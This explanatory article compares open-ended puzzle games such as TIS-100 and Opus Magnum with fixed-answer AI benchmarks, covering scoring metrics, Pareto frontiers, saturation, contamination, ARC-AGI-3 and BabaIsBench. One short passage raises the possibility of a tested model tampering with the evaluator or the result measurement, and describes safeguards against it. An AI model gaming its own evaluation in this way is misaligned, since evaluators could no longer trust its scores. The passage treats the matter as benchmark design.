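# Open-ended puzzle games as tests of frontier AI models, compared with benchmarks that have fixed answers

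## How puzzles with many working solutions differ from tests with one answer

Open-ended puzzle games accept any working solution and then score how good it is. The player builds a machine or writes a program, the game runs it, and if it works, the game reports how long it took, what it cost or how much room it used. Players return to puzzles they solved years ago to bring those numbers down. The studio Zachtronics has made several such games and uses the label itself. Its page *About TIS-100* calls the 2015 game an "open-ended programming game", and the Steam shop page for *Opus Magnum*, its 2017 game, calls it an "open-ended puzzle game".

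AI evaluators usually measure models by asking them questions with known answers and counting how many they get right. Some now use games instead. In November 2026, Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) compared sixteen language models with records that players of TIS-100 had built up over a decade. People disagree about whether this kind of contest reveals more about a model than an ordinary test does, and much of the disagreement is about how each kind of test marks an answer.

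### Three ways to mark the same task

A fixed-answer benchmark consists of questions that each have one accepted answer. For example, an evaluator could ask for the result of doubling every number in the stream 3, 7, 12, and the only accepted answer would be 6, 14, 24.

The evaluator could instead ask for a program that doubles whatever stream it receives. Many different programs do this, so the evaluator has to run the model's program and check its output rather than compare its text with a stored answer. The result is still either a pass or a fail, which makes the task a fixed-goal puzzle. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) sets this task and six others from TIS-100, and counts each one as solved once a program passes all of its test cases. Most coding tests for language models work the same way. So does Baba Is You, a game without any programming in which the player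 pushes words around to rewrite the rules of a level, because it records a win however odd the solution is.

Like a test with one answer, an open-ended puzzle game checks whether a solution is correct, but it also measures how efficient the solution is. Two programs that both double each number in an input stream get different scores if one is faster or shorter. In *If You Can See Something for its True Essence*, a study of the puzzle game TIS-100, the literary scholar Gregory Phipps describes the primary objective as getting a working program and the second as optimising it.

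So whether a test is open-ended depends on how it is scored, not on the game itself. Pola and colleagues turned an open-ended game into a fixed-goal test by dropping the scoring. Tests that aren't games can also use open-ended scoring. *ALE-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from contests on the programming site AtCoder, where entrants plan delivery routes or crew schedules. These problems have no known exact solution, so the contest can only score one attempt as better or worse than another.

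### The rules of TIS-100

In TIS-100, the player programs an imaginary computer from the 1970s. It has twelve small processors, called nodes, in a grid four wide and three high. Each node runs its own program of at most fifteen lines, written in a simple assembly language. The language has instructions to move, add, subtract, negate and jump to another line, but none to multiply, so the player has to build multiplication from the others. Each node can store two numbers, each from −999 to 999. ACC holds the number in use, and BAK holds a spare that a program can use only by copying ACC into BAK or swapping the two. In some puzzles, a few of the nodes are out of order or serve only as memory.

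Input enters at the top of the grid and output leaves at the bottom. Neighbouring nodes exchange numbers through ports. Much of the difficulty is in the timing, because a node that sends a number has to wait until its neighbour takes it, and a node that reads has to wait until a number arrives.

The game scores a working program on cycles, nodes and instructions, and lower is better for all three. Cycles are the time steps the program takes to process the test data. Nodes are the processors that contain code, and instructions are the total lines of code across those processors.

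The doubling task shows how these diverge. Suppose the input enters above one column and the output leaves below the column next to it. In a simple solution, the top node uses three instructions to read a number into ACC, add ACC to itself and pass the result on. Three more nodes relay the result to the exit with one instruction each, for a total of 4 nodes and 6 instructions. According to the *TIS-100 Hacker's Guide*, a player's reference to the language, reading and adding take one cycle each and passing a number to a neighbour takes two, so this program delivers a number every four cycles.

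In a faster program, the first node sends the incoming numbers alternately to two neighbours, which double them. A fourth node collects the results in the right order and a fifth passes them to the exit. This program outputs a number every two cycles, but it uses 5 nodes and 11 instructions. Both programs are correct, and which one is better depends on what the player wanted.

### The rules of Opus Magnum

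Opus Magnum sets a similar problem in the form of alchemy. The player gets sources of atoms and a picture of the molecule to deliver, and builds a machine on a hexagonal grid to make it. Arms grab atoms, swing them around and drop them, and some arms extend or ride on tracks. Glyphs, which are symbols on the board, change the atoms that lie on them. One kind turns an element into salt, and another bonds two atoms together. Each arm repeats a sequence of instructions.

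The tutorial puzzle, Stabilized Water, requires a molecule made of one water atom bonded to one salt atom. Biggieblog's *Playing Opus Magnum by different rules*, by a player who once ran the game's community leaderboard, describes a simple solution. Two arms each grab a water atom, swing twice, drop it and swing back, with the second arm one cycle behind the first. One glyph turns a water atom into salt, and another bonds the two atoms. After the machine delivers six molecules, the game marks the puzzle as solved and shows the scores.

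Opus Magnum scores each solution on cost, cycles and area. Cost is the total price of the parts. Biggieblog's *Optimizing Cost in Opus Magnum* explains that the game sets no budget, so an expensive machine still counts as a solution. Cycles are the time steps up to the sixth delivery, and area is the number of hexagons the machine has used by then. PC Gamer's *Perfectly solving Opus Magnum's puzzles is impossible, but that's OK* points out that size, cost and speed conflict, so nearly every working machine is better than most others at something. After a player solves a puzzle, the game shows a histogram for each metric of the best scores other players have reached. A player's best cost and best cycle count may well come from different machines.

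Unlike the other puzzles, "production" puzzles require the machine to fit into small walled chambers. The game scores these puzzles on the number of instructions instead of the area, according to Biggieblog's *Optimizing Instructions in Opus Magnum*.

### Whether the number of solutions is infinite

The solution space of a TIS-100 puzzle, meaning the set of all solutions that its rules allow, is finite, and the instruction list in the *Hacker's Guide* is enough to work out an upper limit. A move instruction takes one of 2,007 sources (eight registers and ports, or any whole number from −999 to 999) and one of eight destinations, which gives 16,056 possible lines. Add, subtract and one kind of jump take only a source, which adds 6,021. The five remaining jumps can each go to any of fifteen lines, which adds 75. Four instructions with no argument and the blank line add another five. The total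 is 22,157 possible lines, leaving aside comments and the names of labels. Twelve nodes have 180 lines between them, so the upper limit is 22,157<sup>180</sup>, or about 10<sup>782</sup>.

Nearly all of these programs are useless, and many of the rest differ only in where their parts are placed, but there are still too many to try them all. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>. Clever search can rule out large groups of programs without testing each one.

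Opus Magnum has no such limit. Its ordinary puzzles take place on what Engadget (2018) called "an infinite hex grid", and the player can keep adding parts, so the number of possible solutions is infinite. Biggieblog's *Using Opus Magnum computers.. irrationally* notes that any one solution still has a finite number of arms, tracks and instructions.

One might expect the walled production puzzles to be the exception, since only so many parts fit into a chamber. They are not, because the instruction tape can go on growing. Biggieblog's *Approaching a Limit (Mathematically)* describes a machine that the player Rolamni built for a chamber puzzle called Logistics. It spends some time setting itself up, then repeats a twelve-cycle loop that makes one product per round, then clears the board and begins again. The more copies of the loop Rolamni writes on the tape, the less the setting up and clearing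 away matter. With N copies, the average number of cycles per product, which players call the rate, is

12 + 175 / (N + 8)

In Rolamni's family of solutions, six copies give a rate of 24.5 and eighty give just under 14. Each added copy lowers the rate slightly, but no number of copies brings it to 12, so the family has no best solution. Players had to impose a limit of 16,384 instructions for solutions on their leaderboard, which stops Rolamni's family at 201 copies and a rate of 12.84.

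The official metrics do not have this problem because cost, cycles and area are whole numbers that cannot fall below zero, and any collection of such numbers has a smallest member. Every puzzle therefore has a lowest possible cycle count, even on an endless board, whether or not anyone has found it.

A solution space can also change when the maker changes the rules. Opus Magnum got its first official expansion in March 2026, as Hardt (2026) reported in *A triple release lineup*. Zachtronics' *About Opus Magnum* lists three new glyphs, and the expansion also added an instruction that permanently stops an arm. With that instruction, Biggieblog lowered the record rate for the puzzle Alcohol Separation from 3.02 to exactly 3 and used about 16,000 fewer instructions. Earlier record holders could not have found this solution because they did not have the instruction.

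### The Pareto frontier

Every solution in Opus Magnum gets three scores, so players need to define what makes one solution better than another. They use the Pareto frontier, a concept borrowed from economics. Biggieblog's *Tracking the global Opus Magnum records* (2023) explains it with a puzzle called Purified Gold, in which the machine turns lead into gold.

The fastest machines for Purified Gold finish in 112 cycles. The obvious way to build one is to give every move its own arm, but that is expensive. A player called NoHatCoder got the cost of a 112-cycle machine down to 425 by using arms that carry four lead atoms at once, and others then worked on reducing the area. One of the 425-cost machines scored 425/112/76 (cost/cycles/area), and a later one scored 425/112/55. The later machine costs the same, takes the same time and fits into less space, so no weighting of the three metrics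 would favor the earlier one.

A third machine scores 540/112/50. It is smaller than the 425/112/55 machine but costs more, so which is better depends on whether saving space or money matters more.

One solution beats another outright if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of solutions that no other solution beats outright, and the scores of any solution on it form a frontier point. Of the three machines, 425/112/76 is off the frontier, and the other two are on it as long as nobody produces a solution that beats them outright.

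A solution can add a new point to the frontier without setting a record on any score. If the frontier held only those two machines, a machine scoring 480/112/52 would join them because it is smaller than the first and cheaper than the second. It would not have the lowest cost or the smallest area, though, and it would only tie on cycles. Wincon counts a solution as a new frontier point if no player's solution ties or beats it on all three scores at once, and it counts outright records separately.

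The players' leaderboard records the frontier of the solutions found so far, and any point on it may later be beaten. The true frontier would require knowing every possible solution, which nobody does. Even the known frontier can contain many points. In early 2018, a small community effort collected 33 unbeaten scores for Seal Solvent, a fairly simple puzzle. Each added metric gives a solution another chance to be best at something. After the leaderboard grew from three metrics to seven, a player called Grimmy brought the number of points on the tutorial puzzle's frontier to 786. Turning such a frontier into a single grade for a model requires further choices, and evaluators differ on them.

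### Terms from AI evaluation

A program called a simulator runs each submitted solution, decides whether it works and measures it, so nobody has to check thousands of them by hand in the game. The TIS-100 leaderboard uses killerbee13's *TIS-100-CXX*, which runs a program through the game's fixed tests, prints its cycles, nodes and instructions, and can then try it on random data. A program that passes the fixed tests but fails some of the random ones is flagged as a cheat. Opus Magnum has ianh's *omsim*, whose documentation lists a few situations in which it still behaves differently from the game.

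The harness is the software around the model. It supplies tools, memory and feedback, limits time or attempts, and can greatly affect results. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a test built on well-known video games, reports that models placed directly in a game often do little better than random moves, so it adds modules that help them perceive the screen and remember what happened. Pola and colleagues gave models up to five attempts at each task, with error messages in between. Phi-4-Reasoning solved 1 of 92 tasks on the first attempt and 24 by the fifth, with no change to the model itself.

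A cycle count means little without a reference score to compare it with, which can come from people, theory or another program. Wincon uses the players' records. Some Opus Magnum puzzles have a theoretical figure. Biggieblog's *Battling the entire world in Opus Magnum* gives the cycle count of a machine built for speed as 2N + L + 1, where N is the number of atoms it needs from any one source and L is the number of steps the last piece takes from source to output. N is doubled because an arm spends one cycle grabbing an atom and another moving it out of the way. A reference can also come from an automatic solver such as gtw123's *OpusSolver*. Its standard version solves every puzzle in the main campaign but, according to its documentation, not very optimally, so a model that beats it may still be far behind the players.

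A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *SvelteBench Visualization*, the results page of a coding test for the web framework Svelte, ranks 246 models, 31 of which score 100%. Those 31 include both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much lighter model.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may get an answer right by recalling it, and this can't be detected from the score alone. Games with active communities are vulnerable because players publish their solutions. For example, anyone can download the solution files behind the Opus Magnum records. Pola and colleagues chose games with unusual instruction sets because code for them is unlikely to be common on the web, but they still could not rule out that the models had been trained on solutions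 to the games.

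## The case for open-ended puzzle games

Supporters of open-ended tests make four arguments. First, scores can keep rising after a model has matched the best human result. Second, scores can distinguish between models that all solve the same puzzle. Third, a simulator can check solutions exactly and with little compute, without an answer key or human judge. Fourth, the task rewards designing something, weighing trade-offs and repeatedly improving the result, which questions with a single answer do not require. Most of these supporters build tests from computer science or engineering problems rather than games, but they score solutions the same way.

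### Room above the best human result

A fixed-answer benchmark has a maximum score, and models can reach it quickly. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Professors and postdocs wrote most of the Tier 4 problems by doing a few weeks of research and turning the result into a question that a computer can mark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, for each problem, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer and gets one point or none.

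FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, and Epoch AI warned that some of them might resist AI for decades. The best score at the time was about 5% according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, or 6.3% according to AI World. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% in its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The unrounded score was 97.6%, which fits 40 right answers on the 41 problems that are still private. Each problem has now been solved at least once, and henry reports that Epoch AI considers the tier saturated.

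Part of the rise may come from repairs to the test, since faulty problems can lower even a perfect model's score. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. On the corrected version alone, though, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, so no later model can beat Astra by more than 2.4 points.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the usual reasoning test as a text-only task that is easy to grade, takes an expert a few hours and is still too hard for AI. The essay calls this combination obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of the features. One option is to aim well above human ability. Optimisation problems allow this and are still easy to grade. Even if there is a human result to compare with, evaluators need not call the test saturated when a model reaches it. The essay's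 examples include *ALE-Bench* and AlgoTune, which measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs.

In TIS-100, six of the sixteen models that Wincon tested solved at least 53 of the 55 puzzles. If Wincon had counted only solved puzzles, the test would have been nearly saturated at release. But Wincon also calculated each model's "record proximity", on which 100 means matching the players' records, and the best of the six scored 78.0.

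This argument depends on human records leaving room for improvement, and at least one heavily optimised record did. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on a machine with eight graphics processors. Between June 2024 and August 2025, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 175.2 seconds. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, then had OpenAI's model o3 propose about 900 modified programs, and the best took 172.68 seconds. Its main change was to store some of the trained model's large matrices in a less precise number format. The gain was only 1.4%, but it came after more than a year of public competition.

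### Levels with no room left

Headroom differs from puzzle to puzzle, and some easy puzzles have none on at least one metric. In the TIS-100 doubling task, a number has to pass through at least four nodes from input to output. The simple solution described earlier uses four, so it can be improved only in cycles or instructions.

The same thing happens outside games. One well-known problem is to fit a number of unit squares into the smallest possible larger square. Nine unit squares fill a three-by-three square, so nobody can improve on that. The best arrangement of ten tilts some of them and needs a square with a side of about 3.707. For most larger numbers, nobody knows the minimum.

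Wincon's models found no new frontier point on 37 of the 55 TIS-100 puzzles. Some of the players' records on those puzzles may be optimal, and others may be beatable but too good for these models in the time they had. Without a proof of the minimum, an evaluator can't tell which records are optimal, and so can't say how much of the gap between 78 and 100 a better model could close, or how far above 100 it could go.

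Even when a solution can still be improved, improvements get harder to find. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) tests models on repeatedly improving solutions to 47 engineering tasks. Its results suggest that the chance of an improvement falls roughly as one over the number of attempts so far, and the size of each improvement falls roughly as one over the number of improvements so far. On that pattern, a model finds about as many improvements between its 10th and 100th attempts as between its 1st and 10th, but the later ones are smaller. An open-ended test may therefore show less and less difference between strong models, even if their scores never reach a ceiling.

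### Telling apart models that all succeed

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both solved 53 of Wincon's 55 puzzles, so a fixed-goal test would rank them equal, but their record proximity was 69.9 and 66.0 respectively. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52 puzzles, one fewer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but had a higher record proximity, at 70.2. Wincon takes this as evidence that solving a puzzle and optimising the solution are different skills.

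Evaluators could also try to separate strong models by setting harder questions, but pass-or-fail marking then tends to hide differences among the lowest-scoring models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. One of those four may have come close on a dozen problems while another got nowhere, but both would score zero. A test that gives credit for any working solution, and more for a better one, is less likely to produce such ties.

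A finer scale does not guarantee a reliable ranking, however. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both solved all 55 TIS-100 puzzles, with record proximities of 78.0 and 77.2. Wincon resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty in that gap and got a range of −0.7 to +2.4 points, so either model could be better. Jin and colleagues had a similar problem with the speedrun. After 50 rounds of proposals for each model, the best program took 173.28 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4, 174.48 for GPT-5 Thinking and 174.78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude came first even though it struggled to produce acceptable programs, and Jin and colleagues thought that GPT-5 might overtake it in a longer run. A difference of about a second would be easier to trust if each model had done the speedrun several times.

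### Checking solutions without an answer key

Answer keys contain mistakes, even when experts write them. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to henry, two AI models flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians then reviewed the problems one by one. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction, in January 2026, to a problem whose statement was wrong. Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier and adjust their scores.

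Less can go wrong in this way with an open-ended puzzle. The evaluator needs to know what a correct program should output, which is trivial to compute for the doubling task, but can time a program without knowing the fastest possible one. Checking is also easy enough to do very thoroughly. Wincon accepted a new frontier point only after replaying the program in a fresh copy of the game and running it on 100,000 tests, which would be unreasonable to ask of a human judge.

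But this is an argument for automatic checking, and fixed-goal tests can have that too. The Erdős problems have no answer key either, since nobody had solved them when Epoch AI chose them. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Puzzle games do take less work to check, because the player's solution is already in a form that the simulator can run. A TIS-100 program has at most 180 lines. In mathematics, somebody has to translate the proof into Lean first. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and, according to Epoch AI, 1.2 million lines in Lean.

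The checking also has to be secure against tampering by the model being tested. In *Frontier-Eng*, models can't edit the evaluator, and the score comes from the evaluator's log rather than from anything the model writes. Jin and colleagues' software overrides any change a program makes to how the speedrun measures its result. With such precautions, a simulator can measure cycles or cost exactly, though people still disagree about whether these are the right things to measure.

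### Improving something that already works

Most coding tests end when the program passes. *Frontier-Eng* argues that this leaves out most of the value of engineering, because engineers usually spend their time improving designs that already work. One of its tasks is to charge a lithium-ion battery as quickly as possible. The model starts with a safe but slow charging plan and can change the currents and the points at which the charger switches between them. A simulator rejects any plan that breaks the limits on voltage, temperature or damage to the cell, and scores the rest. Higher currents save time but heat the battery, so the model has to find how high it can set them without breaking a limit. It sees the result of each attempt and can try again until its budget runs out, and its final score is that of its best valid plan.

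Opus Magnum players do similar work when they rebuild a machine to save a few cycles. *Frontier-Eng* supports its claim about value with examples, such as a bridge truss that needs 15% less material, rather than with measurements. Still, it is hard to deny that this kind of work exists and that questions with one accepted answer don't test it.

Jin and colleagues also object that ordinary benchmarks consist of problems that people have already solved, so a perfect score adds nothing to human knowledge. In the speedrun, by contrast, getting a better score means finding a faster way to train a language model. Puzzle games share only part of this advantage. A record in TIS-100 is new, and players may learn a technique from it, but nobody outside the game needs a faster program for its imaginary computer.

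Fixed-answer problems can also require a lot of planning and revision. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. But a correct answer earns one point however the model reached it. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

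### The same design in computer science

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to 156 computer science problems, 107 adapted from programming contests and classic problems and 49 taken from current research. The best possible solution to each is unknown or impractical to compute. An expert wrote a reference solution for each problem, and an automatic evaluator runs the model's program and measures the result.

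In one problem, a program must pack polyominoes, shapes made of equal squares joined edge to edge like Tetris pieces, into the smallest possible rectangle. It receives every such shape up to a certain size and must fit them all. The evaluator checks that no pieces overlap or stick out, then calculates how much of the rectangle they fill. In one example, a human expert's packing filled 87% and GPT-5's filled 47%. Both packings were valid, but GPT-5's rectangle was nearly twice as large. The evaluator can change the size limit to create new versions of the problem, which is meant to make memorised solutions less useful.

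To put different problems on one scale, Mang and colleagues compare each result with a trivial solution and with the expert's. The exact formula varies. Where lower is better, a typical one is

score = 100 × (trivial − result) / (trivial − expert)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. In one problem the program has to work out a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers by making guesses and learning how many positions are right. A simple strategy needs about 10,000 guesses and the expert's about 6,000. A program that needs 8,000 therefore scores 50. One that needs 5,000 would score 100, the same as the expert.

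Most *FrontierCS* problems give no credit for beating the expert, even though they leave room for better solutions. The square-packing problem is an exception, since the best human solution scores 95 and a better one can earn the remaining five points. For the other problems, Mang and colleagues plan to improve the reference solutions or tighten the constraints as models catch up. Earlier scores would then no longer be comparable with new ones unless someone reran the old programs under the new rules.

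On the contest problems, human experts scored 95.4. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 29.4 with one attempt per problem and 52.1 when the best of five attempts counted. Claude Opus 4.5 came second on one attempt, with 15.0. On the research problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score on one attempt, 29.4, and GPT-5.1 Thinking had the highest for the best of five, 47.2. Much stronger models have since replaced these, which date from 2025. The gap between experts and models was also partly due to how Mang and colleagues chose the contest problems. They accepted a problem only if the expert's solution was significantly better than the best model's. The models also had to submit their programs without running them.

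Mang and colleagues conclude that models often produce code that works but lacks the ideas that would make it good. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the trivial solution on 54% of the contest problems at the first attempt, but it averaged only about 28 points on those problems. More thinking did not reliably help. GPT-5 Thinking scored 15.3 at medium reasoning effort and 12.6 at high.

Mang and colleagues could see why GPT-5 Thinking often scored poorly on the polyomino problem. The program has to output a list of how it moved and turned each piece, and the model often used the same list to keep track of the packing while it worked. This made it hard to find free space or notice overlaps. About 30% of its attempts were invalid, and the others scored between 20 and 70. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to keep the rectangle as a two-dimensional grid and convert it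 to a list only at the end. With that change, nearly 80% of attempts scored between 80 and 85. This is one model on one problem, but a pass-or-fail test would have marked most of the original attempts as correct and would not have shown the difference between the two ways of storing the packing.

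## The case for fixed answers and fixed goals

A pass-or-fail mark leaves out information, but it is easy to interpret. Evaluators don't have to choose a metric, and readers can compare results across models and years. Supporters of these tests would rather deal with memorised solutions by writing new puzzles or keeping puzzles secret than by changing the scoring.

### What a simple mark makes easier

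Of the two TIS-100 doubling programs described earlier, one uses fewer nodes and instructions, and the other outputs numbers twice as fast. Before an open-ended test can rank the models that wrote them, someone has to decide how many instructions a cycle is worth. A pass-or-fail test doesn't require that decision because each program gets one point.

Evaluators who combine results from different puzzles must also choose a common scale, because a saving of ten cycles may be trivial on one puzzle and a record on another. *FrontierCS* scores each result relative to a trivial solution and an expert's solution. If the expert had found a better solution, models that fell short of it would have scored lower for the same programs.

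With pass-or-fail marking, each point represents one working solution, however difficult the task. Two of the 92 tasks in *ISA-Bench* are to repeat each input unchanged and to write an interpreter that reads and runs a whole program. Pola and colleagues give one point for each.

Error bars are also simple. If a model solves a share p of n independent puzzles, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

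For a model that solves 60 of 100 puzzles, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%. Wincon had to resample the TIS-100 results to get a similar range for record proximity. The error bar on a solve rate is easy to calculate, but it can still be wide. For a model that solves three of seven tasks, the standard error is about 19 points, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. The formula also assumes that the puzzles are independent, which is doubtful for levels of one game that rely on the same trick.

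Perhaps the strongest of these arguments is that fixed answers let researchers compare scores across years. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test for AI, in 2019, and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds the test's successors. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks, and that the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that commercial models were scoring above 90% by the end of 2025. Contest entries and commercial models did not run under identical conditions, but a solved task meant the same thing throughout, whereas a score based on players' records would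 have shifted whenever somebody improved a record.

### Games that no model has seen

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 kept their official test tasks private, but *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this was not enough. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's correct code for matching numbers to colours, though the prompt had not mentioned it.

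The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that it launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In the game labelled ka59, the player has to discover by trial and error that they can switch between two characters and must push shapes to match outlined targets. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they do not use green to mean "go".

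The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak. Only the foundation and a few partners have the last 55. The foundation uses these to score its competition, and contestants must submit their code to be tested on them. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and share few of their mechanics, so training on the public games should help less with the rest.

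The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. All this took a lot of work, and the foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, told Push to Talk that it had to hire eleven game developers.

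ARC Prize (2026) states that because of the hidden set, "these games can't be memorized." A model can't memorize the exact levels unless someone leaks them, but it may still gain from practice on similar games. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Kamradt replied that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

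### How ARC-AGI-3 uses human action counts

Each ARC-AGI-3 level has a fixed goal, but the score also depends on how many actions the model takes to reach it. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time, and kept the game only if at least two finished it. The human baseline for each level is the upper median of the action counts of the people who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, this is the third-lowest count.

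If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took, the score for a completed level is

level score = (h / a)², with h / a counted as at most 1.15

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so there is no penalty for thinking longer before each one. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, when it could earn at most 4% for the level. A model that beats the baseline gets some extra credit, which can make up for a lower score on another level of the game. The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives about 132%.

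Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the game's score, the second two fifteenths, and so on up to five fifteenths for the last. A game's score can't exceed the combined share of the levels the model completed. The overall result is the average across all games.

These rules can rank a model that fails above one that succeeds. A model that completes the first four levels at the human pace and fails the fifth gets 66.7%, while one that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. So the best-known recent test on this side of the argument also rewards efficiency. Unlike an Opus Magnum player, the model can't practise a level and then submit a polished solution, because every exploratory move counts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that models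 are not told how they will be scored. The foundation could have marked the same secret games as won or lost, so the argument for unfamiliar puzzles does not depend on how they are scored.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July 2026, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100.00%. Two other recent models scored lower, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% and Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

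The jump between July and September is partly due to a new test setup that lets models keep their earlier reasoning. On the plainer setup that the foundation uses to compare companies, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

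### Secret positions with one best move

In *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), Epoch AI keeps the game secret but scores answers against an ordinary answer key. The test consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. To make the puzzles, a program samples random games, advances them to the middle and keeps the positions that have a single best move. The model reads each position as text and submits one move. It gets a point if the move matches the key and nothing if the move is wrong, illegal or missing.

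Generated positions are much cheaper than hand-built games, and Epoch AI can presumably make more if these leak. Epoch AI keeps the game secret to stop developers from preparing for the test, which would be easy if they knew the game. But it also withholds the prompt, sample positions and records of what the models did, so outsiders can't check the answer key. That is a real drawback given the errors in FrontierMath, although the kinds of mistakes experts make when writing questions by hand are less likely here. The marking is also strict, because a move almost as good as the best one earns nothing.

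### Baba Is You: levels, time and money

BabaIsBench shows how much an evaluator can learn from a fixed-goal test by recording more than the score. Piotr Migdał and Piotr Grabowski built it by taking the levels and rules of Baba Is You from the game's files and giving models a text version. A model can make moves, see what changed, undo moves or restart. In one early level, a wall surrounds the player's character, and the words WALL IS STOP make it solid. After breaking up that sentence, the player can form FLAG IS WIN and walk to the flag, or form WALL IS WIN and touch the wall. Either counts as a win, regardless of the number of moves.

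Migdał and Grabowski reported the first results in July 2026 in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Each model had three attempts at each of the eight levels in the opening stage, with an hour per attempt. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each won all 24 attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash also solved every level at least once, but it averaged 111 turns per attempt and cost $98, while Sol averaged 11 turns and cost $12.

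The researchers then gave the stronger models one attempt at each level of the next stage, the Lake, with practically no time limit. Fable 5 and Sol each solved every level except a bonus level called Sunken Temple. Fable 5 was 3.1 times as fast as Sol, but Sol cost 47% less.

For a human comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed a recording of the Twitch streamer Vinny, who had played the game live on the day it came out. Vinny was about 4 times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as Sol, and also solved Sunken Temple. Vinny is only one player, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Vinny had learned from the earlier levels, while the models started each level without that experience. But the game was new to Vinny, whereas solutions had been online for years when the models played it. The researchers searched 522 winning runs for memorised solutions and found none that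 had helped.

In August, Migdał, in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, added newer models. The results on the Lake included these:

| Model | Levels solved (of 15) | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 2 h 36 min | $53.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 6 h 46 min | $61.96 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 | 9 h 11 min | $55.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 9 h 16 min | $31.42 |
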